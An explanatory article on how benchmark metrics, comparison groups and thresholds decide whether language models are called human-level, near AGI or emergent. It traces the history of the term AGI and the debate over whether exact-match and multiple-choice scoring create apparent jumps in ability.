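# Thresholds for calling a language model's reasoning emergent or close to general intelligence

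## What a threshold is and which labels it supports

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with intelligence of roughly human breadth. People define that phrase more precisely in competing ways, and the disagreement has become practical because of language models, which are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce text such as answers, essays or computer code. Researchers, companies and commentators call some of these models "emergent", "near AGI" or simply "AGI", but they don't share an operational definition of any of these terms. An operational definition states a procedure and the result that determines whether the term applies.

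Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, 2025) compares them to student exams. Marking the answers produces a score, such as 72%. A threshold, or cut-off, is the score or condition at which an evaluator applies a label, much as a driving examiner fails a candidate who makes too many faults. Driving examiners get their threshold from a public authority, but no body of comparable standing has set one for AGI, so people who use the term choose their own, often without stating it.

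### The chain from construct to label

Every verdict on a model starts from a construct, the property a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes the term from social science and contrasts a model's capabilities with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. Checks on whether a benchmark measures reasoning are indirect. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and their scores should correlate less with scores on benchmarks of unrelated abilities. Psychologists call these patterns convergent and discriminant validity.

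Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a short form of the chain in *Measuring what Matters*. A task stands in for the construct (they prefer the word "phenomenon"), a metric turns the answers into a score, and the score supports a claim. In the GSM8K benchmark, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the key exactly. To reach a verdict such as "human-level", the evaluator also needs an aggregation rule, which combines several scores into one; a comparison group of people, whose performance sets the standard; and a threshold.

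Suppose a developer gives a model 100 puzzles and it answers 72 correctly. Here is one way to decide whether its reasoning is human-level.

| Link | In the invented case | Chosen or measured |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Reasoning | Chosen |
| Test | 100 written puzzles: 40 in arithmetic, 40 in verbal deduction, 20 about shapes in space | Chosen |
| Metric | Exact match with the answer key | Chosen; the count of 72 matches is a measurement |
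| Aggregation rule | Every puzzle counts equally | Chosen |
| Comparison group | Adults in general | Chosen; their average score of 65 is a measurement |
| Threshold | A higher score than the group's average | Chosen |
| Label | "Human-level reasoning" | Chosen |

On these terms the answer is yes, since 72 exceeds 65. But the only measurements are the counts of correct answers from the model and from the people. The evaluator chose everything else and could reasonably have chosen differently.

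The same answers can put a model just below a threshold or far below it, depending on how the evaluator combines the scores. Suppose a model solved 38 of 40 arithmetic puzzles, 30 of 40 verbal deduction puzzles and 4 of 20 puzzles about shapes, while adults averaged 65% on each part. An evaluator who thinks the three abilities are equally important will average the model's percentages (95, 75 and 20) and get about 63%, slightly below the adults. An evaluator who thinks a reasoner is only as good as its weakest ability will use the lowest score, 20%, which is far below them. Science News reports that many developers publish a single accuracy value for each benchmark, with no breakdown by type of question, so outsiders often cannot redo such a calculation.

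The metric can matter just as much. Suppose that six of the model's 28 errors were right in substance, for example "the baker" where the key has "baker". The model scores 72 under exact match, but a marker who accepted those six answers would give it 78. If university graduates average 74 on the same puzzles and make no such slips, the model is below them under exact match and above them under the marker's scoring. This is a realistic worry. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences and found that 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact match for at least part of the scoring. They also found that 21.1% required answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult.

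The graduates also show how much depends on the comparison group. If the average is 65 for adults, 74 for graduates and, say, 91 for people who set puzzles for a living, a strictly marked 72 is better than the average adult but worse than the average graduate or puzzle setter. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that "better than the average human" leaves open at least three choices: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Conditions that are easy to forget include whether the people had pencil and paper and a reason to try, and whether the model had a calculator or several attempts. For a model, many of these conditions depend on the harness, the software around it during the test, which controls its memory, tools and number of calls. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with a human baseline in only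 32.4% of the articles.

Even if evaluators agree on every other link, they can disagree about the threshold. "Human-level" could mean above the average adult or above nine adults in ten, and the model may well fail the second test. The score would also have been somewhat different if the developer had drawn another 100 puzzles from the much larger set it might have used. If the puzzles are a random sample, the standard error of a proportion p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.045 for p = 0.72 and n = 100. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly 63% to 81%, which includes both the adults' 65% and the graduates' 74%. An evaluator who requires the whole interval to be above the threshold will refuse a label that another evaluator grants on the same score of 72%. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing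 results.

Careful work on the later links can't make up for a weak first one. If the model learned from text that included the puzzles, or close copies, then 72 may measure memory. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises this problem about standardised tests such as the bar exam in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). A good result could come from a system that regurgitates its training data or from one with flexible ability. Researchers also don't always agree on what the construct is. Of the articles in the review, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something with many possible definitions or no clear one. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured the intended property.

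Verdicts that depend on the evaluator's choices need not be arbitrary. Once the evaluator states the choices, anyone can repeat the steps, reach the same answer, and argue about whether a given choice suits the purpose. An employer who needs arithmetic done, for example, may reasonably ignore the puzzles about shapes. When people repeat the label without the choices, readers can't repeat the steps or judge whether the choices suit their purpose.

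### Where the word AGI came from

The gap between construct and test is older than the term AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing took up the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define its terms. He thought it absurd to settle their meaning by common usage, which would amount to taking an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. The game supplies most of the chain: a test, a metric (the rate of wrong identifications), a comparison group (men who play the same part) and a threshold (wrong as often as with the men).

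Turing's paper leaves open whether the imitation game measures thinking. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, so failing the game would prove little. He also expected people to disagree about whether the game was an appropriate substitute for the question "Can machines think?" He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions, but he did not make this a condition for passing.

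The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came much later. Science News dates it to the middle of the twentieth century, but that date fits the goal better than the phrase. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term, has heard of no use earlier than 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which discusses future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He gave no test for whether a system met this definition, and his argument hardly needed one, because it was about how such machines would affect the balance of power if they existed.

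The term "AGI" returned as a book title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book appeared under that name in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later. He acknowledges that the term has weaknesses, since no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside highly abstract mathematics.

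The term still caught on. Mitchell told Scientific American that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Its meaning then changed. According to Science News, AGI at first meant a machine that could do any task a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field limited the definition to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the "economically valuable" ones. Each change made the definition easier for existing systems to meet.

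Intelligence itself had no agreed definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They thought it was too early to give up on a definition, because many of these make the same point in different words. They combined the common features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

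This definition describes the construct well, but it does not specify the goals, the environments or how wide the range must be, so it cannot by itself settle whether a given model qualifies. Some of the differences between definitions in the collection would also matter a good deal in a test. Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, while the psychologist Herbert Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". A model that solves hard problems but cannot learn a new skill meets Minsky's definition but not Woodrow's. Aguilera Briones sees the same split in present-day definitions of AGI and argues that three of the most cited measure three different quantities, rather than giving rival estimates of one. If that is right, better data alone will not reconcile them.

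### Labels for systems short of undisputed AGI

With no agreed threshold for AGI, writers have coined various phrases for systems that seem to approach it, but few of these phrases come with a test. In 2023, Microsoft researchers applied the phrase "sparks of AGI" to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, but no score separates a model that has sparks from one that has none. According to Aguilera Briones, the two sides in the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model did and disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

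"Emerging AGI" has the best claim to a stated condition. It is a level in a 2023 scheme by researchers at Google DeepMind, for systems that match or slightly outdo an unskilled person across many kinds of task that need no physical action. So the scheme names a comparison group and a threshold. Yet Scientific American notes that its authors specified neither the tasks, nor how many of them make a system general, nor a way to establish the human skill level, and two evaluators could therefore apply the condition in good faith and disagree. (Despite the resemblance, "emerging" in this sense has no connection with "emergent abilities", a term for what appears as models grow larger.)

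The other phrases are looser. Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, "proto-AGI". Bauschard, who writes about education, lists what he finds missing, including open-ended invention and superiority at most economically valuable work, but he attaches no scores to the items. At the model's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", which Bauschard reads as a claim about history, not a measurement result. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Brockman specified no definition, test or evidentiary threshold. Headlines use other variants, such as "AGI-like qualities" in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

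"AGI-adjacent" is another of these looser phrases, with no agreed test. People use it informally for a system they think is near AGI or shows part of it. These claims need different evidence. Showing that a system is near AGI requires a scale with a fixed place for AGI on it, while showing that it has part of general intelligence requires a list of the parts and a threshold for each. The model in the invented case, with 95% in arithmetic and 20% on shapes, would have one part of human reasoning by almost any standard, but under the minimum rule it would be far from having all of it.

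## What "emergent" means and where each definition draws the line

Unlike "AGI-adjacent", "emergent" has several definitions that researchers have tried to apply to data, and they draw the line in different places. The word can mean an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack, one that nobody could predict, one that nobody trained the model to have, one that appears once training error falls below some level, or a reorganisation inside the model. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, include the claim that language models have emergent properties among five common claims that they consider not completely false but subject to caveats that people seldom mention. One important caveat is that evidence for emergence under one definition is often not evidence for it under another.

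### Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones

The most cited definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper measures size by the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or by the amount of computation used in training. To apply the definition, a researcher gives the same test to models of several sizes and plots their scores against size. The ability counts as emergent if the scores stay near chance up to some size and then rise well above chance. The definition is still in use, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it, adding that the abilities appear "suddenly".

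Many of the 2022 examples came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. On one of its arithmetic tests, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. GPT-3 stayed at chance on a test of word meanings even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test at 540 billion parameters, without the proposed architectural changes. Wei and colleagues also apply the definition to techniques. For example, asking a model to write out its steps before answering improved results only at about 100 billion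 parameters.

The definition does not specify how small the smaller models should be. A model with two parameters fails every test, so any ability of any larger model would count as emergent. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics, Wei credits this point to Tal Linzen and agrees that it could be good to state a size, though he doubts that many people are making this objection.

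It also doesn't specify how far above chance a model must score. For example, Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives accuracies for addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, and describes only the increase from 8% to 80% as sudden. Two three-digit numbers have 1,799 possible sums, so a blind guess would be right about 0.06% of the time. The 8% accuracy at 13 billion is more than a hundred times that, which supports a threshold there. Someone who wants sums done correctly would put the threshold at 175 billion, or say that even 80% is too low.

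Whatever the cut-off, the model sizes reported for emergent abilities in 2022 reflect how developers trained models at the time and are not fixed properties of the abilities. Wei and colleagues noted that a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA can outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more and better-filtered text.

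Whether a model of a given size gains an ability can depend on the random seed, which sets such things as the model's starting values, even when the training data is the same. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. They trained hundreds of models at each size, changing only the seed. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As size increased, performance could jump suddenly with one seed and climb steadily with another. Models with a single layer always failed on the longer sums, however wide they were, so there was a minimum size for success, but the typical model succeeded only at a size well above it. "Present in larger models" can therefore mean that a larger model is able to learn something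 or that it usually does, and a plot with one model at each size cannot distinguish the two.

### Scores for sudden improvement on BIG-bench

BIG-bench's creators tried to replace judgement by eye with a number. They proposed a score for "breakthroughness", which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, call the emergence score and use in arguing that the metric produces most of the jumps. Take models in order of size, with scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Then:

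Emergence score = s × (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

Here s is +1 if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest score does, and −1 if it belongs to a smaller one. The numerator is the total gain and the denominator is the size of a typical step, so the score is high when most steps are small and one or two are very large. A companion score, linearity, uses the mean instead of the median, so a single large step increases the denominator and steady improvement scores higher.

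The accuracies for three-digit addition (1%, 8% and 80%) rise in steps of 7 and 72 points. The squares of these steps are 49 and 5,184, and the square root of their median is about 51. Dividing the total gain of 79 points by 51 gives an emergence score of about 1.5. A straight climb from 1% to 80% over three models would score 2.0, so by this measure the jump is less emergent than steady improvement. If the researcher adds two smaller models that both score 0%, the steps become 0, 1, 7 and 72, and the square root of the median square falls to 5. The emergence score rises to 16, compared with 4 for a straight climb over five models. This is about ten times the original score, although the accuracies of the three larger models haven't changed.

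The formula also has no cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the score "only suggests emergence", so they also used hand-assigned labels. Wei and colleagues had classified 210 BIG-bench tasks this way. They acknowledged that "near-random" is subjective and that any numerical rule would be too, so two of them went through the tasks together and labelled a task emergent only when they confidently agreed. Their lists contain 67 emergent tasks, of which 25 first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) uses a much smaller selection of six "breakthroughness" tasks and twelve "linearity" tasks, with a cut-off also chosen by the research team.

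The breakthroughness score and the hand labels can conflict. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that the BIG-bench study found high breakthroughness on a task about identifying chemical elements, but the hand labels put the periodic-elements task among those that improve smoothly. The labels also vary between tasks that seem to need the same ability. "Simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, "modified arithmetic" was emergent, and no model beat chance on "multistep arithmetic". Each label therefore applies to a particular task and set of models, and extending it to arithmetic in general requires further argument.

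### Unpredictable, or not trained for

Wei and colleagues treat unpredictability as a consequence of their definition. If all the smaller models are guessing, a researcher who extrapolates from their scores will predict that larger models will guess too. But an ability that is absent in small models can still be predictable if some other measurement improves earlier and can be used to forecast when the ability will appear. Wei himself also cites tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply, so an ability can be unpredictable without being absent in small models.

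Unpredictability therefore needs its own test. Someone forecasts the larger model's result from smaller models, with a stated method and margin of error, and the ability counts as unpredictable if the actual result falls outside that margin. Wei reports that some of GPT-4's results were predictable from models trained with about a thousandth of its computation, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from a model trained with half the larger model's computation. When he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that a smoothly improving measure could predict scores on exact-match or multiple-choice tests. Researchers have since worked on this, and Berti and colleagues list several forecasting methods, including ones that use training loss or results on related tasks. If such a method works for an ability, the ability is no longer emergent in this sense, even though the model has not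 changed.

Other people call an ability emergent when nobody trained the model to have it. Wei makes this point too, noting that developers asked only for a prediction of the next word and the model learned to do other things as well. Berti and colleagues find a similar usage in the media, where "emergent" covers whatever a model picks up implicitly during pre-training, the long initial phase of learning from general text. This definition can apply to a single model, without comparing models of different sizes. If an ability qualifies whenever developers did not set it as a goal, nearly everything a next-word predictor does counts as emergent.

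A stricter version would also require that the training text did not teach the task in some other form. This is much harder to establish because outsiders usually do not know what the text contained. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that text may act as a kind of programming language, so that training on enough of it implicitly programs the model to do arithmetic. They argue that the more of the world language already describes, the weaker the claim that an ability is surprising.

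### A level of training loss

Du and colleagues keep the form of the 2022 definition but replace size with pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a loss of 2.2 corresponds to a probability of about 11%. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This deals with the problem of LLaMA and GPT-3, because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger model trained on less.

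This definition comes closest to a numerical threshold. In the experiments behind it, models scored at chance on two exam benchmarks and two sets of mathematical word problems until their loss fell to about 2.2. The number applies only to models that share the same architecture, training text and way of splitting that text into tokens. Another developer's model could have a loss of 2.0 because its tokens are shorter and easier to guess, yet be worse at predicting text.

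### A compressed description inside the model

Wei and colleagues trace their idea of emergence to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and that nobody can understand them simply by extrapolating from a few particles. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives the example of gold, which is shiny although a single gold atom is not. He defines emergence by this kind of novelty, in which the whole has a property its parts lack. Sudden change and unpredictability often accompany it, but in his view nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient.

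This test alone is too easy for a language model, since no single parameter can add or translate and so both abilities pass. Krakauer and colleagues make it stricter by asking for evidence of coarse-graining, which means replacing many details with a few quantities that are still enough to predict what the system does. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from bulk quantities such as pressure, without tracking the molecules. For a language model, researchers would have to look inside the network and find a compressed description that explains or predicts the behaviour without reference to individual parameters.

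On this view, a jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. The description of water as a fluid is a case of emergence without a jump. A computer program may be useless until the programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but Krakauer and colleagues don't count that jump in performance as emergence.

They ask for more evidence from language models than from crystals because they distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex structure comes from many simple parts following simple rules. Quartz's electrical properties, for example, arise from how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed or trained the atoms to produce them. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system takes in structure from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit an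 enormous amount of human writing, so training may have built the model's impressive behaviour piece by piece, much as an engineer would.

A knowledge-in system can still be emergent. Evolution shaped each bird in a flock, but three local rules (keep apart, align with neighbours, stay together) explain how the whole flock avoids an obstacle. The case is convincing because researchers know both the rules and the resulting behaviour, whereas for language models they usually know only the behaviour.

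Krakauer and colleagues say that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold: growth that produces a new organisation with a simpler description, a rapid change of the same kind, compressed internal representations that the model uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and generalisation from one task to others. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. However, a later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues find only weak evidence that it causes the model's correct predictions.

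The conditions have no cut-offs, so two researchers could disagree about how much compression is enough. Berti and colleagues make the conditions more practical by asking whether a simple circuit inside the network tracks the ability, whether interfering with that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether someone who knows the circuit's state can ignore the rest of the parameters. Researchers have not yet asked these questions about most of the 137 abilities that Wei's group catalogued, so whether those abilities are emergent in this sense is unknown.

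A defender of the 2022 definition might answer as Wei did to a different criticism. He argues that people who ask a model for 15 + 23 want 38, and that a benchmark should measure the behaviour they care about. Which definition is better depends on what the label is for. A developer who worries that a dangerous ability will appear without warning needs to know whether it is predictable, and finding a tidy internal mechanism would do little to reassure them. A scientist who wants to know whether the network has reorganised itself will learn little from the score alone.

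### Three-digit addition and strategic planning

Wei's group wrote their definition for cases like addition in GPT-3. Reasoning models are a harder test of it. These are language models that developers train further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and that do more computation while working on an answer. Berti and colleagues describe how rewards for exploration shift these models from procedural planning (how to carry out the steps) to strategic planning (the overall approach).

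| Meaning of "emergent" | Three-digit addition in GPT-3 | Strategic planning in a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones | Yes, at 13 or 175 billion parameters, depending on the cut-off | Undecided: a change during reinforcement learning is not a comparison of sizes |
| Unpredictable from smaller models | Yes, for someone who extends the line of early accuracies; no, if another measure gives a good forecast | Undecided without a forecast made before the training |
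| Not trained for | Yes, if only the developers' stated goal counts; uncertain if the text taught it | Depends on whether a reward for exploration counts as training for strategy |
| Appears below a level of pre-training loss | Undecided without accuracies plotted against loss; word problems passed in other models | Does not fit, because the change comes after pre-training |
| Compressed internal description does the work | Not shown by accuracy | Not shown by a change in behaviour |

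Only one cell in the addition column is a plain yes, and even there the model size at which the ability appears is disputed. The column would have different entries for the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained on sums. With some random seeds, these models gain the ability suddenly as size increases, but addition is clearly something they were trained for.

The definitions based on size and loss assume that developers improve models mainly by making pre-training larger, but reasoning models also improve through reinforcement learning. If a developer takes two identical copies of a pre-trained model and gives only one of them reinforcement learning, both will have the same number of parameters and the same pre-training loss, but only one may plan strategically. A researcher then can't use size or loss to locate the point at which the ability appears. The researcher could plot the ability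 against the amount of reinforcement learning instead, but that would be a new definition with its own threshold.

### Why emergence is not evidence of generality

A very narrow ability can appear suddenly, so emergence alone doesn't show that a model is becoming more general. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) is about an artificial look-up task called the retrieval problem. At a given level of difficulty, a model with too few layers cannot solve it, while one with enough layers can learn to. This is a clear case of an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, but it doesn't show whether the larger models can do anything else.

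Broad ability can also grow smoothly. Wei and colleagues describe general-purpose models overtaking systems that developers had tuned for single tasks. GPT-3 set records on two question-answering benchmarks, PaLM on three arithmetic reasoning benchmarks, and Flamingo on six visual question-answering benchmarks. This was a large step towards generality, but Wei and colleagues do not count these abilities as necessarily emergent, because the scores had risen along smooth, predictable curves. Du and colleagues saw similar steady progress on eight English and Chinese datasets, which covered factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to.

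Breadth and suddenness can also occur together, as in the MMLU results from 2022. The complexity-science definition comes closest to linking them, because generalisation is one of its five conditions, but an ability can qualify through the others. Krakauer and colleagues therefore distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as the use of a few compact ideas, often connected by analogy, to solve a broad range of problems. Their example is the inverse-square law, which physicists carried from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. A calculator has many efficient functions but cannot adapt them to new purposes, and a model that had learned addition could have the same limitation, even if it had learned suddenly.

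## Whether sudden jumps come from the model or from the metric

Most claims of emergence rest on a plot in which scores stay near chance up to some model size and then rise steeply. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the models in such plots had improved steadily as they grew, and that the researcher's choice of metric made this improvement look like a jump. They used "emergent" for changes that are both sharp and unpredictable, a narrower definition than Wei and colleagues'.

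### How a steady improvement can look sudden

The argument has five steps:

1. As the models in a family grow, their loss per token falls smoothly, often along a power law.
2. The probability of producing the right token therefore rises smoothly, because that probability is e^(−loss).
3. Many benchmarks do not score tokens. They give credit only if the whole answer is right (exact match) or only if the correct option has the highest probability (multiple-choice grade).
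4. Such metrics turn a smooth rise in the token probability into a curve that is flat at first and then steep.
5. A flat-then-steep curve is therefore what a steadily improving family of models would produce, and it is no evidence of a sudden change inside them.

The mathematics for exact match is short. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer has L tokens, the whole answer is right with probability of about p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For answers of five tokens:

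| Probability p of a right token | Exact match, p⁵ | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, p rises by 0.1 and the average number of wrong tokens falls by 0.5. Exact match rises by only 0.05 between the first two rows but by 0.26 between the last two. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 20 tokens, a model with p = 0.5 gets the whole answer right about once in a million attempts, and one with p = 0.9 does so about 12% of the time.

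Exact match changes the shape of the performance curve but keeps it continuous, while multiple-choice grade makes it discontinuous. On a question with two options, a model whose probability for the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no credit to full credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size and the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a fixed value. The result on a single question therefore jumps, but the average over a whole benchmark rises steeply only if the scores for many questions pass that value at about the same model size.

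The formula p^L assumes that token errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this is untrue, but that the approximation still gives curves like the published ones. They also treat p as equal for all tokens and ignore answers that are too long or too short. Independence matters because errors often cluster. Suppose a model with p = 0.5 gets every token right in half its answers and every token wrong in the other half. It still makes 2.5 errors per answer on average, but its exact match is 0.5 instead of the 0.03 in the table. With p = 0.9, exact match could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on how the errors cluster.

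There is a more serious gap between the average loss and the probability of a particular answer. Du and colleagues point out that pre-training loss is an average over every token in every document, and that the loss on a given answer need not follow it. If one training token in 10,000 belonged to the answer to a sum, a sudden drop of 2 in the loss on those tokens would lower the average by only 0.0002. The average can therefore change smoothly even if the model learns a rare skill suddenly, and only experiments can show whether the learning was sudden.

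### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues began with GPT-3 because outsiders could query it. They asked four models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two two-digit numbers and to add two four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two solved examples. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy followed the familiar curve, flat and then steep. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. On that measure, the models improved smoothly with size. However, the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the results don't show how performance changes between those two sizes.

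The experiment also exposed a second artefact, caused by small test sets. On a test with n questions, the lowest score above zero is 1/n. A model with p = 0.3 gets a five-token answer fully right about 0.24% of the time. On 100 questions it has a 78% chance of scoring zero, while on 10,000 it would get about 24 right. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, in line with p^L. The small models therefore had some of the ability, although an evaluator may reasonably decide that 0.24% is too low to count. Hu and colleagues later developed a measure called PassUntil to address this problem. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), PassUntil has effectively unlimited resolution, and small models are enough to predict a larger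 model's chance of solving a given problem.

Other developers had not made their models publicly available, so for the second test Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that a real gain in ability should show up under any reasonable metric. By the emergence score, possible jumps occurred under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. By Wei's hand-assigned labels, they occurred under 4, and exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of them. That percentage would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all BIG-bench results that use those two metrics, since more jumps will appear under a metric that is used more often. A few jumps are also probably due to chance, because Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations.

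They also rescored tasks on which LaMDA, a Google model, had shown jumps in multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. This metric adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better.

Du and colleagues dispute this result. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 0.25 gets 0.75. The score halves even though neither model has learned anything about the questions, so an improvement should count only if the score falls below the one for guessing. Du and colleagues suspect that the published LaMDA plots divide the Brier score by the number of options, because the smallest model's result would otherwise be implausibly good. If they are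 right, the guessing scores for the four plotted tasks are 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model does better than guessing. That would mean every smaller model lacked the ability, even though the curves are smooth.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt gains. They trained autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then rebuild it) of different sizes, and the error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as size increased. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got similar jumps with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for getting every character in a set right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created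 the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they do not claim language models are incapable of emergent abilities.

### Wei's reply and thresholds under continuous metrics

Wei grants that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric, but he argues that emergence still matters because exact match is often what users want. He adds that partial credit is arbitrary. If the correct answer is 38, an answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but nobody can say how many marks that closeness deserves. This is a good reason to keep exact match in a benchmark, but it doesn't answer the claim that the jumps come from the metric, since a model can improve steadily while its exact-match score stays low and then rises suddenly.

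Wei also replies that some jumps appear even under smoother measures. On a BIG-bench task of transliteration with the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss has a large kink, and in another case metrics that award partial credit still rise sharply at the same model size. He also considers the objection that enough intermediate model sizes would make any curve smooth. He agrees that one extra parameter will not take a model from 50% to 90%, but argues that nobody trains models at such fine intervals and that the rise still could not be predicted from the flat part of the curve.

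Du and colleagues tested this more systematically by saving copies of three models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, after about every 43 billion tokens of training. They scored the copies on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, using accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score. The threshold at a loss of about 2.2 appeared on all three metrics. The Brier score had improved before that point, but only towards 0.75, the score for guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found emergence under a probability-based metric, on MMLU and on a common-sense question benchmark.

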